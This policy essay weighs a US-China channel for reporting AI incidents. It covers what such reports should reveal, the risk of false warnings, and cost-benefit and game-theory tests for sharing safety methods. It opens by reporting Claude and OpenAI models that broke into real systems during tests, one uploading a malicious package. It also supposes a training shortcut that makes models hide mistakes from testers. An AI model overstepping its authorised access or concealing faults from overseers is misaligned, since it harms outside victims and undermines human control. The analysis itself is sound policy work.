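Between late July and early September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

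Like Anthropic, OpenAI has had this problem. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June, during a training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had accessed individual patients' records.

It's unclear whether Anthropic's accidents would have justified an urgent warning to China. They probably fall outside Elmgren and Koh's definition because they required no large-scale response. Under the eight criteria, the answer depends on whether a developer has lost control of a model when it attacks a real target that it treats as simulated. If so, officials would escalate at step 3. If not, they would probably treat the accidents as near misses and send an alert. The two governments would have to settle this kind of question in advance.

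The table uses Anthropic's case to sort the contents of a report. The last two columns list what a lab might know after such an accident, not what Anthropic published.

| Field | What a rival government needs | What would reveal capability | What could expose an unrepaired weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | A model under test entered real systems; whether it has stopped | A step-by-step record of the attack and how long each step took | The software flaws the model used |
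| Who was affected | Whether its own country's systems were among the targets | Usually little, though a well-defended victim implies a skilled attacker | Names of victims that are still vulnerable |
| Cause | The test machine had an internet connection by mistake | The design of the test, which shows what skills the lab is looking for | Details of the setup, if other tests still use it |
| Model details | Whether the model is still running, or copies have left the lab | Size, training methods, test scores and unreleased status | Where the lab keeps its copies |
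| Safeguards that failed | The type of safeguard, here isolation from the internet | How the lab detects and controls unusual behavior | The exact gap, until someone closes it |
| Fix | A check that other labs can run themselves | Training changes that also make the model better at its work | Which systems still lack the fix |

An incident report can leave out the step-by-step account of what happened. Readers can understand the danger from one sentence about a model entering real systems. If the report lists every step, they can compare the model with their own and perhaps copy its methods. Victims may need technical details to find out what the model did on their computers, but the sender can give those details to them alone.

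The cause, by contrast, is usually safe to share. Advice to make sure the test machine can't reach the internet would help any lab run safer tests, but it would not help it train a better model. A deeper explanation is riskier to share. If engineers traced the recklessness to a particular training method, a warning about the method would help other developers, but its full details could also show them how Anthropic trains its models.

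An incident report can leave out most details about the model, such as its size or its score on a hacking test. A rival government does need to know whether anyone can still stop the model, because a lab can switch off a model on its own servers but can't recall copies that have spread elsewhere. Ruhl suggests that an incident agreement could also include notice of major training runs and new military AI systems. Such notices might prevent some misunderstandings, but they would reveal a lab's plans rather than its accidents, so it would be easier to start without them.

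Timing matters most for the part of the report that describes failed safeguards. An exact description of a gap could serve as instructions for an attacker until engineers have closed the gap everywhere, after which it becomes a useful lesson.

The fix can be simply to stop the risky activity. In October 2026, after finding that Claude had taken other unintended actions on real websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Other labs could do the same without knowing anything about Claude. If a lab instead retrained its model to take evidence that its surroundings are real more seriously, it could share the aim of the training and a way to check the result but keep the training data private.

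An urgent notice about an accident like the one with the malicious package could be very short. The times and details in this one are invented:

*"At 09:00 UTC an AI system under test in the United States began entering outside computers without authorization. This was an accident. The developer disconnected the system at 11:30. It had uploaded a harmful software package to a public repository, and users in China may have downloaded it. Remove the package and search for the attached file fingerprint. We are confident about the package but do not yet know how many computers it reached. Next update at 18:00."*

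A Chinese security team could act on these sentences immediately, even though they don't identify the company or the model or describe a software flaw. The team can use the times to choose which records to search, although the times also show how quickly the developer reacted. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has suggested that cooperation start with roughly this sort of limited technical information, but has warned that distrust between the governments could slow it.

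### Embarrassment, propaganda and false reports

Companies have good reasons to dislike such reports. A lab that admits an accident may lose customers, and an American lab may fear that Washington will share its report with Beijing, which will pass it to Chinese competitors. Governments can leave out the company's name, but there are so few frontier developers that the recipient may guess it. Governments could also follow the example of aviation, where international rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame. A promise not to punish honest reporters would encourage labs to report to their own government, but it couldn't stop a foreign competitor from exploiting what it learned.

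A hostile government could also use a report as propaganda. The American and Chinese governments already accuse each other in public over distillation and chip controls, and either could announce that the other had confessed to losing control of its AI. Confidentiality rules would help only as long as both sides kept them, so officials should write every notice assuming it will leak. If an accident has damaged Chinese computers, Chinese engineers may discover it anyway, and an early notice gives Chinese officials the American explanation before they form their own. An accident that has caused no damage abroad usually needs no urgent notice, and the lab can share the lesson later without a date or a name.

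False reports are more dangerous. A government could invent a threat so that its rival shuts down an important service, or describe a deliberate attack as a malfunction. The recipient can protect itself against an invented threat by matching its response to the evidence:

*worth acting if: chance that the warning is true × harm avoided > cost of acting*

Suppose a real attack would cost China $1 billion and prompt action would prevent all of it. If it would cost $1 million to search for a harmful package, the search is worthwhile as long as the warning has more than a 0.1 percent chance of being true:

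*$1 million ÷ $1 billion = 0.1 percent*

If the notice instead urged China to shut down a service at a cost of $500 million, Chinese officials would need to believe it was more likely true than false:

*$500 million ÷ $1 billion = 50 percent*

Even officials who distrust the sender can use a warning that takes little effort to check. A file fingerprint is especially helpful because engineers can use it to look for the file themselves. A government also has reason to avoid sending false alarms, since after repeated ones nobody would act on its real warnings.

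A false excuse is harder to deal with, because if Beijing called a cyberattack an accident, American officials might be unable to disprove it for months. But Beijing can already deny responsibility without a channel, and the Americans could use the technical facts in the notice to protect their systems while they kept investigating. Under Elmgren and Koh's ban on assigning blame, they could also accept the notice without accepting its explanation.

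### What a warning reveals about the sender

A warning also shows that the sender noticed something. If American officials told Beijing that thieves were copying a Chinese lab's model, Chinese investigators would ask how the Americans knew, and might find and close a source of American intelligence. Bessent's version of the channel largely avoids this problem because each government reports on its own models. An American notice about an American model would normally rely on the developer's records, and everyone already assumes that developers monitor their systems.

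Even then, the timing of a notice reveals something about the lab's monitoring, which is evidently good if the lab reports an intrusion ten minutes after it began, but not if it takes three weeks. Senders can leave out how they discovered the problem, and when they share a lesson later, they can leave out the time as well. In an emergency, they should send the notice right away, because delaying it to hide how good their monitoring is could do more harm than letting a rival know.

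A rival could also probe the channel by causing small incidents and seeing which ones led to a notice. If an incident led to none, the rival would learn that the other side had missed it. A high reporting threshold makes this tactic less attractive, since the rival would have to cause a serious incident and risk discovery.

Accidents in other countries are the hardest case. Ruhl imagines China learning that a lab in a third country has a model that is making money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. If China learned this by spying on the lab, a warning to Washington could expose the operation. Gomez and colleagues found a similar problem in a Russian influence campaign, which intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors had pieced together without data from AI developers. The sender could limit the warning to what the recipient can confirm independently,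 such as the accounts making the trades, and leave out how it found them. If even that would expose the source, the government would have to weigh the risk to the source against the damage the model could do.

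## Does cooperation pay when neither side trusts the other?

The incident channel is the most concrete result so far of official AI talks between the United States and China. These talks have been rare and have mostly produced agreements to keep talking.

### Official contacts since 2024

| Date | Contact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials meet in Geneva | Discussion drifts into politics and trade |
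| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi meet | Both affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Presidents Trump and Xi meet in Beijing | They agree to start a government dialogue on AI |
| September 2026 | Trade negotiators meet in New York and Washington, followed by a summit | First session of the dialogue; agreement on an incident channel |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Washington reports an agreement on military AI; no confirmed second session |

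The Geneva talks suffered because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to MacCarthy and Schonander's Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). The nuclear statement six months later was easier because it required so little. Neither president made his commitment depend on the other's, and MacCarthy and Schonander think the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce the statement.

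Official dialogue then lapsed until 2026. MacCarthy and Schonander trace its revival to April 7, when Anthropic announced that it would limit its Mythos model to selected partners. The company included no Chinese institutions and refused a request from a Chinese think tank. At the Beijing summit a month later, the two presidents agreed to talk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep such models away from "nonstate actors".

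The first session took place during trade talks from September 20 to 23. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026), in *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*, said that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the session and that the next would follow by the end of November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a social media account linked to Chinese state television, reported that negotiators had run short of time and left the details for November, when they would discuss what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what should happen if a government fails to report one.

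It is unconfirmed whether the November session took place. Bessent had expected officials to meet in Shenzhen, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Xinhua's account of the presidents' meeting there on November 19 doesn't mention the session. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as due in November. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the presidents' meeting may have replaced the session.

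AI came up in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterward that the presidents had agreed humans must take part in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But Bessent didn't say what makes an action "major" or how much a human must do, and Xinhua quotes Xi only on keeping AI under human control in general. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

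### Three proposals for limited cooperation

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, proposes "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). Each country would make its own AI safer to protect its own people, whatever the other does. The two would share warnings about new threats and selected methods of testing for dangerous abilities, but they would not trade promises.

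This plan doesn't require trust. If Chinese officials say they are testing for a certain danger, their American counterparts can ask how. The answers will often show whether anyone has thought seriously about the problem, even if they can't prove that a lab runs the tests. Sheehan also argues that governments that know nothing about each other's precautions will assume there are none and feel pressure to skip their own. American officials could also learn from Chinese regulators, who have spent four years building a system for registering and testing models.

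The plan's weakness is that it leaves each government to make every hard decision on its own. If one of them understands a danger and decides to accept it, even good talks won't change that. Sheehan concedes that the approach may not be enough, but considers binding agreements unrealistic for now.

MacCarthy and Schonander also want an exchange rather than a negotiation, and they are more specific about what to leave out. Experts from government agencies would meet regularly to discuss a short list of dangers, including cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable software in critical infrastructure. They would not discuss chip controls, Chinese access to American models or whether China should stop publishing its models' weights. Leaving these out would protect the talks from the disputes most likely to wreck them. Even some supporters of tougher chip controls accept that the issues can be separated.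 Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants the United States to keep the largest possible lead, says tighter controls would not rule out cooperation on safety.

The two governments have instead made the AI dialogue part of their trade talks, where a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt it. Ng (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the trade truce lasts only until January 10, 2027. Advice on reliability, one item on the Brookings list, would help a competitor's products as well as its safety, because every customer wants a model that invents fewer facts and writes less faulty code.

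Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks politics is a bigger obstacle than technology. *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026), published in May, says that American and Chinese experts had quietly kept meeting in Track II dialogues, where they discussed loss of control, cyberattacks and biological weapons. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) recommends that the governments start with misuse by terrorists and criminals, whom neither government wants to help. The two governments could agree on kinds of infrastructure that nobody should attack with AI, and name emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

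Xiao criticizes Washington for asking for cooperation on shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a threat, and Beijing for asking for serious technical talks without having publicly said what it wanted from them. As evidence that the countries need each other, Xiao cites the July attack on Hugging Face by agents built on OpenAI models, which an open model from China's Z.ai helped contain. The example supports publishing models more than it supports official dialogue, because the defenders could download the model without involving Chinese officials.

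The proposals differ most over how far the talks can be kept separate from the rest of the relationship. The American proposals would let chip restrictions continue alongside the dialogue. Xiao wants both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a session. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips China rents in other countries. The presidents still met and discussed AI, which suggests that leaders can tolerate such a clash. If the expert session didn't take place, the new restrictions may have been one reason, but there is no evidence either way.

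### Would talks reward copying or buy Beijing time?

An American opponent of the talks could start with distillation. Bessent met He for the first AI dialogue two weeks after three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. A Chinese developer might conclude that copying carries no penalty and even helps its government secure talks.

But refusing to talk wouldn't punish the developers either, because a company can keep distilling Claude's answers after diplomats cancel a meeting. Sanctions or better checks on accounts would affect it directly, and Washington can use both while the talks go on. Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies this summer. The objection would be much stronger if the United States dropped such measures to keep the talks going, or if the exchanges supplied the training methods distillers want.

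The second charge is that Beijing would use the talks to delay restrictions while its labs catch up. Talks can cause delay only if Washington holds off on restrictions because of them, and the November chip rules suggest that it hasn't. Bessent also said after the summit that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. But following Xiao's advice to avoid new restrictions just before a session would make the charge more plausible. With presidential meetings in May, September, November and December, plus separate expert sessions, the United States would have few weeks left to act.

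### Does Beijing have reason to see safety as containment?

Many in China suspect that American concern about safety is a way to hold the country back. *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, supports dialogue but accuses Washington of contradicting itself by calling for AI cooperation while restricting technology exports. China's commerce ministry described the proposed sanctions as double standards and "AI hegemonism", according to Xiao.

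China has some reason to suspect that the United States would use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI. McGuire has written that the talks should aim for safety agreements that would place "some constraints on China's development of AI", along with modest ones on American capabilities. The US government's testing center has a duty to secure American dominance in standards. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that if American officials used safety talks to press China to stop releasing open models, Beijing would see an attempt to limit its competitiveness. Chinese developers have spread their technology by releasing models openly, and Washington encourages American companies to do the same.

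A Chinese lab also has a practical reason for caution, because if it admits that one of its models behaved dangerously, American officials could cite the admission as grounds for banning its products. Two House committee chairs already want to keep Chinese models out of federal contracts.

A limit on training or release would slow a Chinese lab down, but a test that the lab can run privately wouldn't. China can therefore accept warnings and testing methods while refusing limits, which is close to what Sheehan proposes. Gilad Abiri goes further, arguing in Caixin that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, so the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. That discussion would be more useful, but it would also revive the Chinese fear of limits.

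### A break-even test

These positions rest on different guesses about how much good an exchange would do and how much it would give away. A simple test puts the guesses side by side:

*share if: fall in the chance of a common accident × its cost to you > chance of a leak × chance the rival would not have learned it anyway × cost to you of the rival's gain*

A common accident is one that would hurt both countries, wherever it started. Suppose an American lab discovers that a popular training shortcut causes models to hide their mistakes from testers. The lab develops a check for this and is deciding whether to send it to Chinese labs. The numbers that follow are invented.

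Sharing the check would lower the chance of an accident that costs the United States $100 billion from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. That figure already allows for the possibility that Chinese labs would have found the fault themselves. There is a 20 percent chance that the check also reveals an unpublished training method, a 25 percent chance that Chinese labs would not soon have learned that method anyway, and a cost to the United States of $1 billion if they gain it:

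*benefit: 0.1 percent × $100 billion = $100 million*

*cost: 20 percent × 25 percent × $1 billion = $50 million*

The lab should share. The next table shows how far each estimate would have to move, with the others unchanged, to change that answer. The ranges are also invented.

| Estimate | Value used | Answer changes to "keep" if it is | A cautious range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of an accident | 0.1 points | Below 0.05 points | 0.01 to 0.5 points |
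| Cost of the accident | $100 billion | Below $50 billion | $20 billion to $500 billion |
| Chance of a leak | 20 percent | Above 40 percent | 5 to 35 percent |
| Chance the rival would not have learned it anyway | 25 percent | Above 50 percent | 10 to 90 percent |
| Cost of the rival's gain | $1 billion | Above $2 billion | $200 million to $20 billion |

Each estimate would have to change by a factor of two to change the answer, so the most uncertain estimates matter most. The lab can judge the chance of a leak fairly well, because it can have an expert read the document and remove the revealing parts. The five conditions drawn from the joint ventures help it estimate this chance and the chance that the rival would have learned the method elsewhere. But nobody has a record of catastrophic AI accidents from which to calculate how much one more safety check would help. The cost of the rival's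 gain is just as uncertain. Over the ranges in the table, the estimate of how much the check helps moves the benefit between $10 million and $500 million, and the estimate of the rival's gain moves the cost between $10 million and $1 billion.

Much of the American disagreement about cooperation is over how much harm a rival's gain would do. People who expect AI progress to accelerate think it would do far more harm than people who don't. People in the two groups could agree on every technical point in a document and still disagree about sending it to Beijing.

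The test also clarifies an example from Sheehan, who suggests that Americans should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. Suppose that "25 percent safer" means cutting the 1 percent chance of the $100 billion accident by a quarter:

*25 percent × 1 percent × $100 billion = $250 million*

Sharing is then worthwhile if a 2 percent gain in Chinese capability would cost the United States less than $250 million. If the initial chance of the accident was only 0.1 percent, the limit falls to $25 million. The two percentages alone are not enough to decide whether to share, because cutting a very small danger by a quarter may help the United States less than a small gain in Chinese capability would hurt it.

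The chance that the rival would have learned the technique anyway makes no difference in this example. If Chinese labs were about to discover it themselves, sharing it would give away little, but it would also prevent few accidents. The same is true of any exchange defended on the grounds that the other side will soon know everything in it. That defense works better when the safety lesson is separate from the knowledge that might leak, as in the first example, and the rival is likely to discover only the latter on its own.

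The answer also depends on whether the lab or the country is deciding. A lab might bear only a tenth of an accident's cost to the country, or $10 million in the first example, but most of the $50 million cost of a leak. It would then keep the check to itself, even though the United States would gain if it shared. According to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, Bessent has argued that AI companies must answer for what their agents do. Holding them responsible would give an American lab more reason to prevent its own accidents, but hardly any to prevent a Chinese lab's. A government that wanted the check shared might have to pay the lab for it or send the warning itself.

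### When safer models arrive sooner

The test assumes that a rival who receives safety help goes on using AI as much as before. It may instead use AI more. If the danger grows in proportion to use, then:

*new risk ÷ old risk = (1 − safety gain) × (1 + growth in use)*

For a technique that makes each use 25 percent safer, the benefit disappears once use grows by a third:

*0.75 × 1.33 ≈ 1*

The benefit in the first example is easier to lose because models became only 10 percent safer. Growth of 11 percent would cancel it, and at about 6 percent the harm from the leak would already outweigh the safety gain. Earlier deployment also brings the rival sales or military advantages, which the test should count as harms.

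Helping a rival with safety speeds it up only if safety concerns were holding it back. This seems uncommon among Chinese companies, since Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 was apparently the first that any of them had publicly attributed to safety. Help with testing would therefore not speed up the release of most Chinese commercial models. Military commanders, however, have good reason to keep an unreliable model away from weapons, and a method that made it reliable could remove that obstacle. Sharing a general method for making models follow orders therefore carries much more risk than sharing a warning to disconnect test machines from the internet.

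### When only one side shares

Sharing can benefit a country even if the other side shares nothing in return. In the first example, the United States gains a net $50 million because Chinese models become safer. This kind of knowledge suits parallel safety work, and an American lab that withheld it until China offered something in exchange would hurt its own country.

Reciprocity matters for knowledge that fails the test alone. Suppose that sending a certain testing method brings the sender $40 million in reduced accident risk but costs it $50 million in leaks, while the side that receives it gains $30 million. If both countries send such a method, each ends up $20 million better off. If only one does, it loses $10 million and the other gains $30 million:

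| | China shares | China keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **United States shares** | Each gains $20 million | United States loses $10 million; China gains $30 million |
| **United States keeps** | United States gains $30 million; China loses $10 million | Neither gains |

The United States saves $10 million by keeping its method to itself, whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both will therefore keep their methods to themselves and miss out on the $20 million each could have had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

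Regular meetings offer a way out, because a country that cheats at one meeting can expect nothing at the next. Suppose each government stops sharing for good once the other has cheated, and let *q* be the chance that another meeting follows each one. Sharing pays better than cheating if:

*$20 million ÷ (1 − q) > $30 million, which means q > 1/3*

So even a selfish government should share if it thinks the chance of another meeting is better than one in three. This assumes that each side can tell whether the other has sent something useful, which isn't always possible with safety research. Whether the November session happened matters because governments that can't count on the next meeting have much less reason to share at the current one. They would do better to exchange small items first.

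Sheehan, like MacCarthy and Schonander, rules out this kind of conditional exchange to keep the talks from becoming a negotiation. They are right about chips, since a government that tests its models only to obtain chips will test them badly. But swapping one safety method for another is different from trading safety for chips. A complete ban on conditions would exclude methods that both countries would gain from exchanging but neither would share without getting something in return.

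### When the other side deceives

A dishonest partner could accept a safety check and never use it. This changes the benefit but not the risk of a leak. If there is only a 30 percent chance that Chinese labs will use the check in the first example, then:

*30 percent × $100 million = $30 million*

The expected benefit is less than the $50 million cost, so the lab should keep the check to itself. Sharing breaks even only if there is at least a 50 percent chance that the recipient will use the check. Many leading Chinese developers report no safety test results, so an American lab shouldn't assume that every recipient will use what it gets. The lab could send the check first to a developer that already publishes its results. Chinese labs should make the same allowance, since American labs may ignore their advice too.

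A partner could also send something false, such as a flawed test that makes dangerous models look safe. The recipient can check the test on models whose faults it already knows, but it can't check a partner's description of unreleased models this way. Hecker learned a good deal when he visited China's weapons academy in 1994, but he didn't learn that its staff were carrying out a nuclear test that week.

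Sheehan's answer to deception is that officials who haven't thought about a danger will find it hard to fake an expert discussion of it. Such a discussion helps to expose empty assurances from people who don't understand the problem, but not deception by a partner who understands the danger and hides it, because expertise makes that partner more convincing. An American lab that relaxed its precautions after a reassuring meeting would risk being deceived in this second way. The safest exchanges are therefore those that would still be worth making if everything the other side said about its own models were false.
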